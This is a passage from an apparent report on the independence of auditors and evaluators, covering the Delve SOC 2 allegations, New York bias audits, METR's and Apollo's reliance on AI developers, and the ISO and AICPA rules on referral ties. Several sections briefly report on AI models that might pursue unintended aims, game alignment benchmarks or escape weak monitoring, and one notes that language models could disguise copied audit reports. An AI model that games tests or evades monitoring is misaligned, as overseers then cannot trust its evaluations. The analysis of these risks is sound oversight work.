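Delve denied the allegations two days later. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* said that Delve doesn't issue reports and that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and give the opinion. It said similar wording is normal because companies follow the same standards, and that Delve uses templates provided by the auditors. According to Delve, the board minutes were also templates, which clients had to review and correct, and clients could bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network.

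Delve's description of its process supports one part of the accusation, that draft reports existed before the auditors tested the controls. In its statement, Delve says the platform first gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft report for the client to edit. The auditors "next" test the controls and issue the final report. This order would be harmless if the draft contained only the client's description of itself and a list of controls. But Delve doesn't explain in the statement why the leaked drafts also contained test results and an opinion.

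In a second statement, Delve offered clients free repeat audits and penetration tests, and promised that they would be able to see communication with auditors. A further round of allegations began on 28 March. Development Corporate, an advisory firm, says these were based on screenshots, videos and data from a whistleblower.

The founders responded differently in early April. Kaushik wrote in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. The company was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that touched audits. But he also accused the leaker of buying Delve's service under false pretences to steal data for a smear campaign, and called some of the claims fabricated. *The Delve Scandal*, Sherry's report for the business magazine Inc., notes speculation that the anonymous author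 had ties to a competitor. Such a motive would be a reason to check the claims carefully, but it could not explain the text of the drafts if the drafts are genuine.

### Documented, disputed and unresolved

Both sides agree that the spreadsheet belonged to Delve, that it linked to draft audit reports, and that the reports shared template text. They disagree about how much text was shared and why. Delve's decision to remove some audit firms is also documented, but Delve did not name the firms in its statement or say what they had done wrong.

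Delve denies writing auditors' conclusions or producing false evidence. It also rejects DeepDelver's description of its auditors as Indian certification mills with little more than mailboxes in the United States. An auditor's location is not evidence of the quality of its work, so the allegation of rubber-stamping has to rest on the reports themselves. Scape, a Delve client, confirmed in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* that Accorp, one of the accused firms, was performing Scape's current audit. Scape also said it had asked Delve for evidence of its auditors' credibility.

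The central question is whether the auditors did their own tests before they signed. Their working papers could show this, but nobody appears to have published them. Commentators have mostly been careful on this point. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Blake Oliver, who writes about accounting, calls the affair a "brazen example of assurance fraud" if the allegations hold up, but adds that he has not verified them.

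As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or state accountancy board seems to have published a finding on whether the allegations are true. Delve faces at least one lawsuit. A plaintiff suing over a data breach at Mercor, which hires gig workers to train AI, also named Delve and one of its clients as defendants, and her complaint cites the whistleblower. A judgment in the case could show whether a person who never saw a compliance report can hold the firm that prepared it responsible.

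The leaked files, as DeepDelver describes them, included no ISO 42001 certificates. YesPress, a site that profiles companies, lists ISO 42001 among the standards Delve added in 2025, but DeepDelver found only four frameworks on the platform, none specific to AI. Several of the clients sell AI products, but the disputed reports concerned their data security. The case is therefore a warning for AI certification from the related market for data security compliance.

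### Was the referral tie to blame?

DeepDelver alleges that the implementer wrote the verdict and the auditor signed it, which is much worse than an auditor examining a client and then softening the verdict. If so, this case can't show how much ordinary referrals bias auditors. Delve also may not be typical of compliance software firms, since it came to public attention because of the scandal.

A referral tie could still explain why an audit firm would agree to such an arrangement. DeepDelver estimated that over six months more than 99% of Delve's clients went to Accorp or a second firm, Gradient, but did not explain how the estimate was made. Even if it is right, it measures Delve's reliance on the two firms. Calculating the firms' reliance on Delve, or referral concentration, would also require each firm's total number of clients, which is not public.

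Price may have mattered as much as dependence. When DeepDelver approached Gradient directly, one of its directors allegedly offered to arrange both ISO 27001 and SOC 2 for less than $2,000. At the $800 a day that the fictional certifier in the ISO example paid its auditor, that would buy less than two and a half days for both audits, with nothing left for overheads. Indian salaries are lower, so the fee could cover more days, but it would still be very little for a conscientious examination.

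Delve also worked for Lovable, a company whose software writes code. Lovable's auditor was Prescient Assurance, which is not among the firms DeepDelver accuses. DeepDelver obtained the audit report and found Delve's usual template in the company description, but the auditor's opinion, tests and results seemed specific to Lovable. Delve's clients apparently got very different audits depending on the auditor. The comparison is rough because it rests on one report, and Lovable may have received special care as a well-known client. DeepDelver also says Prescient accepted Delve's standard board minutes as evidence, which suggests that an implementer's material can mislead even an auditor that runs its own tests.

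Delve's remedies show how much of the audit process it had controlled. It had to promise clients direct communication with their auditors, and it offered them formal engagement letters from the auditors. An implementer that recommends the auditor, prepares the evidence, drafts the report and relays messages between client and auditor can shape an audit without threatening to withdraw referrals.

### What clients and buyers did

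Y Combinator, the startup programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Kocalar described this as "parting ways", according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

Among the clients, Lovable said it had already moved to Vanta, another compliance software firm, in late 2025. Bland, which builds AI agents for phone calls, hired an independent auditor to review its materials, and 11x, which sells AI sales representatives, said it would change providers. Sherry reports that Wispr Flow began an internal audit, found gaps "between policy and implementation" and hired Drata, a rival of Delve's. The finding is useful because it comes from a named company with nothing to gain by admitting it. But it doesn't show that the earlier auditor had skipped any tests, because many companies fall short of their written policies.

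Scape insisted that its security controls existed whether or not anyone had checked them properly, and hired a second auditor while the first continued. This was close to a back-check, except that Scape chose and paid the second auditor too. Switching from Delve to another software firm does less to resolve doubts about a client's controls, because the client may again accept whichever auditor the new firm suggests.

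According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on the reports could be legally liable if the certifications prove flawed. Some of Delve's clients handle American health records, which federal law protects regardless of a SOC 2 report's findings.

Buyers could have noticed problems earlier, because a SOC 2 report lists the controls, the tests and the results, while an ISO certificate does not. According to DeepDelver, quite a few large customers recorded that the report existed without opening it. Others asked for the penetration test and risk assessment behind it, and the writer's company lost several deals because it had no honest answers. This is one client's experience, but it suggests that careful buyers can catch a bad report by asking for the underlying evidence. A buyer who reads only one report is unlikely to recognise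 a template, however closely they read it.

### The AICPA tells reviewers to compare reports

The accountants' own oversight had the same difficulty. Under the AICPA's peer review programme, one accounting firm periodically checks a sample of another's work. Scape described Accorp as peer-reviewed, so if the allegations against Accorp are true, the reviewers either missed the problem or did their review before it began.

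In May 2026, after an April article on the ethics of working with software vendors, the AICPA sent peer reviewers new instructions. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Reviewers should examine a firm's relationships with software platforms and whether its timetables are reasonable. If they see warning signs, they may select several engagements, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with earlier years' reports. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests would probably lead the reviewer to class the engagements as "nonconforming", meaning they broke professional standards in important respects. The firm might then have to revise its quality controls or pay an outsider to review its finished work.

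This should catch wholesale copying. If a firm took 80% of its reports from one template, a random sample of five would include at least two copies 99% of the time. If it copied only 30%, the chance would fall to 47%. A firm could also use a language model to reword each report without doing any more testing, so reviewers will need to examine the evidence behind the text. The questions about timetables are harder to evade, because a firm can't easily hide that it signed hundreds of reports with only a few staff.

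From 1 June, AICPA staff planned to identify upcoming reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and contact the lead reviewers early. In some cases an expert also re-examines the reviewer's conclusions. The AICPA credits this programme with improving the work of both firms and reviewers since the mid-2010s, but the article gives no figures for that improvement and no results from the new instructions.

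The AICPA was also exploring a SOC Quality Center in February 2026, before the allegations against Delve became public. Participating firms could display their membership as a badge of quality. The badge's reliability would depend on the entry requirements and on the AICPA's willingness to expel members. If joining were voluntary, the firms that sign template reports would have the least reason to apply, and software sellers could keep sending those firms clients who had never heard of the badge.

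## How independent are the assessors of hiring tools and frontier models?

The disputed reports in the Delve affair covered how companies protect their data, whereas bias audits and model evaluations assess what an AI system does. Bias audits mostly serve the sellers and users of hiring software. The best-known model evaluations cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which only a few companies develop. Reporting bad results can lose a hiring-tool auditor a client and can lose a frontier-model evaluator its access to the model, even if the developer has never paid the evaluator.

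### HireVue and Pymetrics

HireVue sells software that assesses job applicants through recorded interviews and games. It hired ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, to audit part of its product, and announced favourable results in January 2021. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, objected in *Independent auditors are struggling to hold AI companies accountable* (2021) that the announcement made the audit sound broader than it was. ORCAA had examined one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. HireVue also required readers to accept restrictive terms before downloading the report.

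Raji and colleagues cite this audit as an example of how a company can manipulate a consultant's work by controlling its publication. They add that critics accused HireVue of focusing on fairness and drawing attention away from harder questions, such as whether the product measures what it is supposed to. This does not mean that ORCAA softened its findings. A company that controls the announcement doesn't need a lenient auditor as long as the auditor won't contradict it in public, and other companies may be less willing to hire an auditor who does.

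Pymetrics, which used games to match candidates to jobs, gave its auditors more freedom. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at Northeastern University examined the company's code and data in what they called a "cooperative audit". They checked whether the software correctly applied the four-fifths rule and concluded that it did. Under this rule, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's.

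Pymetrics funded the audit through a grant to the university, and some Pymetrics employees co-authored the paper. An outsider could reasonably doubt the researchers' independence for either reason. But university researchers' salaries and careers don't depend on the next audit, so losing Pymetrics' goodwill would have hurt the team much less than it would hurt a small consultancy. The bigger limitation was that the audit, like other bias audits, did not test whether doing well at the games predicted doing well at the job.

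### The record in New York

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have the hiring tools it covers audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that tell applicants about the tool.

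The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software counts as a covered tool. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level the four-fifths rule treats as acceptable.

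Such good results could appear even if every auditor were strict. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 30 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 25 of those 30 then decide that the law doesn't cover their tool and publish nothing, 70 of the 75 published audits (93%) will show no ratio below 0.8.

The employer, or the vendor that built the tool, usually chooses and pays the auditor. The city's rules also let several employers rely on one audit that pools their data, so a vendor can conveniently arrange a single audit for its customers. The vendor, as implementer, then chooses the assessor for many clients at once. The auditor may risk losing only one contract, but the results of that audit could determine what dozens of employers publish.

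Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Interviewees disagreed widely about who counted as a legitimate auditor, and Groves and colleagues identified four roles that self-described auditors performed. They also found the law's definition of an independent auditor so unclear that auditors, vendors and employers had largely settled its meaning among themselves.

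Assessors elsewhere in the AI market are just as frank about their independence. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" because the field is so undeveloped. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN expects that people will always doubt an assessor's impartiality when the client pays. Shea Brown, head of the AI auditing firm BABL AI, feels sorry for clients because they "can't really tell who's legitimate". These are a few people's opinions, published by a group that campaigns for more independent verification of AI, but assessors have little commercial reason to volunteer such doubts.

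An auditor in New York also has little reason to fear that the city will discover a poor audit. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's consumer protection department had enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. It had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They were checking whether employers had complied, not whether the employers' auditors had calculated the ratios correctly.

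A bias audit should be easier to check than a management-system audit, because much of it is arithmetic and a second auditor with the same data should get the same ratio. The auditor's judgment matters most before the calculation, in decisions such as which applicants to include and how to handle missing information on race or sex. A lenient auditor could make those choices in the client's favour and still calculate everything correctly, so a second auditor would need the raw data as well as the published summary.

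### Dependence on access

A thorough evaluation of a frontier model usually needs the developer's help. The evaluator may want to test the model before release, switch off some of its safeguards, or read the reasoning it writes before it answers. The evaluator may also need to know how the company trains, monitors and internally uses the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) explains that developers typically grant this access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public. Developers can therefore strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the assessor may publish.

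Few companies develop frontier models, so a specialist evaluator can't spread its risk as a certifier with hundreds of clients can. Suppose an evaluator has four equally important developers as clients and a 50% chance of losing one of them if it writes a harsh report. By the formula used earlier for certifiers, honest reporting would be more profitable only if the chance of being caught softening a report exceeded 12.5%. For a certifier with 200 clients and no implementer to offend, the threshold was 0.25%.

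Many evaluators care more about the risks they study than about keeping a developer's cooperation, and donors would have good reason to abandon a nonprofit evaluator that concealed a danger. Still, an evaluator has to weigh publishing one criticism against keeping access to the next model, and it can sincerely conclude that keeping access serves the public better.

### Who pays the evaluators?

METR, an American nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them, is funded mainly by donations. The supporters it lists include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But the companies give it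 access to their models and "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a developer could harm its work by ending the relationship, even though the developer donates no money.

Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deceptive behaviour, generally charges its clients the market rate. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) lists several limits on this arrangement. Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the result. It doesn't take other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it doesn't let staff work on evaluations of organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the cruder conflicts but not the hope of another contract, which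 is the usual weakness when the auditee pays.

Neither funding model is clearly better. Donations mean METR doesn't have to invoice the companies it criticises, but Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic support for independent assessments as unpredictable and insufficient. Fees tie Apollo's funding more steadily to the amount of work it does, but they also tie it financially to the companies that pay them. An evaluator with both donors and paying clients would depend less on either.

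Bias can also come from social ties, not only money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges praises METR's candour but argues that many of its staff would fail the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. The disclosure does not establish that any of METR's conclusions were biased. But social ties deserve some attention, because in the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people favoured the side they had worked for even when their fee was fixed.

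People may also doubt evaluators they consider too hostile to the industry. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism. That movement has supplied much of the money and staff for research on catastrophic AI risks. Some outsiders could therefore think an evaluator is too close to developers, while others think the same evaluator is too eager to find danger.

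### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's work with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is an unusually well-documented case of an evaluator criticising a company it depends on for access. Anthropic asks METR to review parts of its reports on the risks from its own models. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk was very low. It criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model wasn't capable enough.

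That month's criticism was specific enough for a reader to check part of it. The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), covered the harder question of whether Anthropic's models might pursue aims that the company had not intended, which researchers call misalignment. The reviewers thought the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

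Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, and did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented but kept all its conclusions. An assessor can therefore publish serious criticism even when the audited company controls its access and could have stopped publication. But one published review can't show how often assessors hold back, because the public would probably never learn that a company had vetoed a review or that an assessor had toned one down in advance. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in both cases. A finding that the risk was unacceptably high would have tested the relationship much more.

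METR has described some of its own compromises. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used them. The companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could have left the project without the public knowing. METR acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected this design, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

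METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak and marginal claim is often good editing. Letting companies withdraw without readers being told is more worrying, because it can distort the results in the same way as unpublished bias audits. If a fifth company had joined and withdrawn after seeing bad findings, readers would have seen four cooperative companies and thought too well of the industry. METR disclosed that this was possible, and most certificates include no comparable disclosure.

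### More access, less evidence

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. By then the company had begun to give METR much more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's, arguing that evaluators should understand its systems about as well as it does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people would work with company equipment in Anthropic's offices, and that Anthropic could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

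Two publications followed on 5 November. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators, who worked in Anthropic's offices, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The other publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a plausible reason. METR was still allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the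 important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

The October review contained no redactions, but METR had seen only what Anthropic chose to put in its own report. In November METR saw far more, but readers had to trust its interpretation of evidence that METR thought had several plausible readings. Better access improved METR's knowledge and made its judgment harder for others to check, so its independence mattered more.

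Gyges doubts that access on these terms can amount to oversight, since METR is small and Anthropic can revoke its authority. METR had already acknowledged part of this limit in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, where it listed companies' willingness to give access among the factors that would determine how much auditing it did. Ending the arrangement after announcing it so publicly would hurt Anthropic's reputation, particularly if METR explained why it ended. But a company in serious trouble might end it anyway, when outsiders would most need the assessor.

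Even a completely independent evaluator may lack a reliable test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Cotra adds that a model may score well on an alignment benchmark because its training taught it to game the test. When the science is this unsettled, honest experts can disagree, and a biased expert can easily choose the convenient answer.

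### What developers and evaluators want from each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, set out its members' view of third-party assessment in August 2025. It expects outside assessors to confirm a developer's own tests, try different methods, or supply expertise that the developer lacks. It lists independent judgment as a feature of an effective assessment. But developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply, and the Forum says they should provide "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting trade secrets. It also sees outside assessment as complementing internal safety work, not replacing it.

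Caution is reasonable because a leaked model could be dangerous and, as the Forum notes, few organisations can do this work both rigorously and securely. But a developer with something to hide could use the same rules to keep an assessor from finding it. Brundage and colleagues call for access in proportion to the confidence that an audit is supposed to provide. On their four-level scale, the best current practice reaches only the first level, and auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Their paper has contributors from METR, Apollo and AIUC, which would gain from more demand for audits, but it also calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move to or from industry.

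Preparing and assessing can overlap again in the Forum's third function. An outside expert who designs a developer's internal tests is doing an implementer's work. If the same expert later judges whether those tests were adequate, they are assessing their own work. The Forum treats the functions as distinct but says developers may combine them, so a relying party would want to know who performed each one.

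Evaluators have started to write their own rules. METR (2025) reported that its staff had contributed to AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. These subjects belong in one standard, since in METR's work with Anthropic more access had come with less transparency. A common standard could also strengthen evaluators in negotiations, because a developer that disliked one evaluator's terms would find much the same terms elsewhere. That works only if most of the capable evaluators insist on the standard, even when a developer offers early access to an evaluator that doesn't.

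### Where referrals matter

Referrals are a more natural concern in hiring. A vendor can arrange the audit its customers rely on, and buyers who can't judge an auditor's competence will look for recommendations. Fathom reports that large companies seeking an AI evaluation tend to call one of a few well-known names. Chowdhury's company, which evaluates AI, also matches clients with tools made by others. This service is useful, and nothing suggests that the company takes commissions, but it means the same firm does both recommendations and evaluations.

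The New York figures do not separate audits that vendors arranged from those that employers commissioned, so they cannot show whether a vendor's choice of auditor affects the result. Researchers could compare the two groups, ideally for the same tool. They would also need the unpublished audits, since a difference among published ones might only reflect which employers chose to publish.

Frontier developers have little need for referrals because they already know the few organisations capable of testing their models and negotiate with them directly. The main danger is therefore that evaluators depend on developers for access, contracts, free tokens or office space. A ban on referral commissions would not address any of these dependencies.

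Anthropic also names Accenture, a consultancy, as one of its evaluators, an arrangement closer to the ties between implementers and certifiers. In December 2025 the two had announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Claude, so Accenture also implements its client's product. A harsh evaluation could hurt sales from which both firms profit. Accenture may keep the two teams entirely separate, and under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. Accenture is so large that its income from Claude may not count as dependence. Outsiders could judge that only if Accenture published how much it earns from Claude and whether its evaluators' pay or promotion depends on that income.

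## What do current rules forbid, and what do they leave open?

The rules on referral ties depend on what the assessor issues. An accredited certifier that audits companies against ISO 42001 must follow ISO's rules on impartiality, while an accountant who signs SOC 2 reports must follow the AICPA's code of conduct. European and New York law add requirements for a few other kinds of assessor. Frontier-model evaluators such as METR mostly fall outside these rules and rely on voluntary standards such as AEF-1.

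### What ISO forbids

ISO/IEC 17021-1, *Conformity assessment* (2015), sets out the general rules for certifiers of management systems, and the 2015 edition is still in force. The standard's impartiality clauses also appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist that India's accreditation body, NABCB, uses for certifiers that want to certify AI management systems.

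Clause 5.2.9 contains the clearest ban. A certifier's services must not be "marketed or offered as linked" with those of a firm that provides management system consultancy, and the certifier may not suggest that certification would be simpler, easier, faster or cheaper if the client used a particular consultancy. If a consultancy makes that claim about the certifier, the certifier must act to correct it. So if Hartwell's consultant advertised quicker certificates through one certifier, that certifier would break the rule by ignoring the advertisement. Selling preparation and assessment for a single price also seems to break the rule, because it offers them as linked.

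A certifier may pay the consultant for an introduction. Clause 5.2.3 requires certifiers to identify, document and reduce the risks to their impartiality. Note 1 to the clause lists possible sources of risk, including ownership, shared resources, marketing, and commissions or other inducements for referring new clients. But notes in ISO standards cannot create requirements, so a certifier may keep paying commissions if its top management reviews the remaining risk and finds it acceptable. It must refuse to certify if the threat is unacceptable, but the clause's only example is a wholly owned subsidiary that asks its parent for a certificate.

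The certifier must also consult interested parties about these risks, and customers of certified companies can be among them. In principle, the certifier could ask Hartwell's insurer whether a 30% commission worries it. But the certifier runs the consultation, and the clause does not require it to publish the result.

Clause 5.2.7 could restrict referral ties much more. It treats consultancy from a body that "has a relationship with" the certifier as a significant threat to impartiality. The recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait at least two years after the consultancy ends before certifying the client. The clause does not define "relationship", but it refers to the same note that lists marketing and commissions. On a strict reading, a consultant who earns commissions from a certifier could not send it a client she had just prepared. Hartwell would have to wait two years or go elsewhere,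 so most paid referrals would be worthless.

A certifier could challenge the strict reading in two ways. It could argue that, because the two-year gap is "a recognized mitigation", another measure might also reduce the threat enough. It could also argue that "relationship" means something closer than a referral agreement, such as shared ownership. The reference to the note makes the second argument hard to defend, but accreditation bodies have to decide whether to accept it.

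The rules are stricter when the certifier itself prepares the client. Clause 5.2.5 bars a certifier, and any company under its organisational control, from offering management system consultancy. Clause 5.2.8 bars it from outsourcing audits to a consultancy, although it may hire individual auditors on contract. An auditor who has personally advised a client should not take part in that client's audit for at least two years afterwards (5.2.10). A sister company under the same owner is not under the certifier's control, so it falls under clause 5.2.7 rather than the ban in 5.2.5.

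No clause limits how much of a certifier's business can come from one referrer. Clause 5.3.2 requires a certifier to evaluate its sources of income and show that commercial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. A certifier that depended on one consultancy would have to explain why this did no harm, but it would have no numerical benchmark like the rough 15% limit in the Australian auditing standard mentioned earlier.

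### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds for AI

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for AI certifiers (*Information technology*, 2025), mainly restricts what certifiers may sell to their own clients. Clause 5.2.2.1 bars a certifier from advising the companies it certifies to ISO 42001 on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. The certifier also may not recommend specific solutions or carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls an internal audit an "inspection" or "assessment".

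The certifier may check whether a client is ready for the audit, but only to settle the scope and establish readiness. The same company could not legitimately close a client's gaps and then certify the result. The distinction matters for firms like KPMG in Switzerland, which offers both preparation and certificates. A group that sells both services would have to show which of its companies does which job, and how it deals with clause 5.2.7 when they serve the same client.

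The standard also has binding rules for calculating audit time, and a certifier can't use prohibited preliminary work to justify a shorter audit. This should make it harder for a certifier to accept a package price that covers too few audit days.

The conflict-of-interest clauses that ISO/IEC 42006 adds don't mention outside firms that refer clients. It relies on the general standard for those ties, so the same rules apply to a commission for introducing an AI company as to one for introducing a company in any other industry.

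### Is a software platform a consultancy?

The ban on linked marketing and the two-year gap apply only to consultancy. If compliance software doesn't count as consultancy, its seller can do things that the rules forbid Hartwell's human consultant to do.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 defines management system consultancy as "participation in establishing, implementing or maintaining a management system" (3.3). Its examples are preparing manuals or procedures and giving specific advice, instructions or solutions. Generic information is not consultancy, and neither is training that is open to anyone and limited to generic content. The definition doesn't mention software.

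A service that only stored Hartwell's evidence would probably not be a consultancy, and neither would a library of blank templates, which are generic. But many platforms do more. If the software took Hartwell's answers to a questionnaire and produced an AI policy that named its claims agent, its risks and its responsible managers, the seller would have prepared a procedure for a specific client. It is hard to accept that the client wrote the policy and the software merely helped when the client only clicked to approve the text, as DeepDelver says Delve's clients did. Sellers that promise AI agents will do the work for the client have an even weaker case.

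If such a seller is a consultancy, the two-year gap would not begin while a client keeps its subscription. The gap starts when the consultancy ends, and the definition of consultancy covers maintaining a management system as well as setting it up. On a strict reading, the standard would therefore prevent a platform's partner certifiers from certifying its current customers unless they found another accepted remedy.

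Even if the seller is not a consultancy, the certifier must manage threats from any relationship (5.2.3) and respond to threats that arise from the actions of other organisations (5.2.11). But these duties leave the decision largely to the certifier's judgment.

A revision of ISO/IEC 17021-1 could settle the question, but none has been announced. The standard's catalogue entry lists its latest periodic review as closed and shows no successor. In *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015*, ANSI, the American standards institute, treats the 2015 edition as current and applies it to ISO 42001 certifiers. The Japanese Standards Association's *令和8年度第2回ISO上層委員会報告会* (July 2026) reported that ISO's conformity assessment committee had published new editions of the standards for inspection bodies and for certifiers of persons, and was revising the one for product certifiers. It did not list ISO/IEC 17021-1 among them.

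Certifiers have reasons to want the standard left unchanged. When an earlier review confirmed it for another five years, UKAS welcomed the news because a wholesale revision would have forced certifiers to update their systems and retrain their auditors. But without a revision, a definition from 2015 now has to cover software that writes policies.

### The AICPA's guidance of April 2026

AICPA's *Business arrangements with SOC tool providers* (2026), published by its ethics staff on 13 April, directly addresses sellers of SOC 2 software, so American accountants don't have to ask whether a platform is a consultancy. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* also covers this guidance, which applies the existing Code of Professional Conduct and adds no rules. According to WICPA's *PEEC updates guidance on independence in SSAE engagements* (2025), the AICPA's ethics committee had already clarified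 in December 2025 that its independence interpretations cover attestation work like SOC 2, even though it had written most of them with financial audits in mind.

The AICPA's guidance on referrals goes further than ISO's note. A cross-referral arrangement may threaten an auditor's independence, with or without payment, if the auditor gets a concentration of clients from one software seller or deals exclusively with that seller. The AICPA does not say what share counts as a concentration. The auditor has to judge whether the threat is significant and, if it is, apply and document safeguards. If no safeguard is good enough, the auditor should decline the engagement or end the arrangement.

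Bundled fees are more clearly restricted. The auditor must set the examination fee using professional judgment. If the seller controls the fee or ties it to other services, that may impair the auditor's independence. An auditor who knows the software well may charge less because the work takes less time, but not because the client has also bought a subscription. A package could be acceptable if the auditor independently quoted $8,000 for Hartwell's audit and the seller added it to the bill. It would be hard to defend if the seller fixed the total at $6,000 and then told the auditor how much of that was left for the audit.

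Journal of Accountancy also lists contract terms that can interfere with the examination. One is a non-disparagement clause that stops the auditor from telling the client what professional standards require the auditor to disclose. For example, if the software had recorded access checks that never ran, the auditor would need to tell Hartwell, even if this embarrassed the seller. Other terms set fixed deadlines regardless of the auditor's judgment, or let the seller sit in on discussions between auditor and client. The guidance also questions terms that make an auditor pay the seller for access to evidence, since an auditor who refuses to pay might not see enough to form an opinion.

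If a payment in either direction is in substance a referral fee, even one called a software subscription, section 1.520.001 of the Code requires the auditor to disclose it to the client in writing. But the client is Hartwell, which may not care, and the Code does not require Hartwell to tell the insurer.

Accountants have more freedom than ISO certifiers to market themselves jointly with a preparer. They may not guarantee a clean report or call themselves "AICPA-approved", and they remain responsible for misleading claims that a seller makes on their behalf. A contract requiring each firm to help persuade the client to hire both is treated as a threat to compliance with the advertising rule. Being on the seller's list of partners is not in itself forbidden.

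The guidance was written for SOC 2, but it may also be relevant to other attestation work, according to the article. That could eventually include the AICPA's joint offering with AIUC, where the same accountants may deal with the same software sellers.

### The SEC and PeopleSoft

The SEC has a stricter rule, but it covers only ties between an auditor and the company whose accounts it audits. Under paragraph (c)(3) of Rule 2-01, reproduced in Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if it has any direct business relationship, or a material indirect one, with an audit client or with the client's directors, officers or influential shareholders. The rule exempts providing professional services to the client and buying from it as an ordinary consumer. The SEC last revised the paragraph in 2020, when it replaced a reference to "substantial stockholders",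 as the Federal Register's *Qualifications of Accountants* (2020) describes.

The SEC treats profit-sharing between an auditor and a client as impairing independence, even if the auditor did the work objectively. The SEC staff's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017) quotes a 1989 letter to Arthur Andersen on this point, which describes such a venture as creating a "unity of interest". ISO and the AICPA, by contrast, usually ask whether a threat to independence has been managed.

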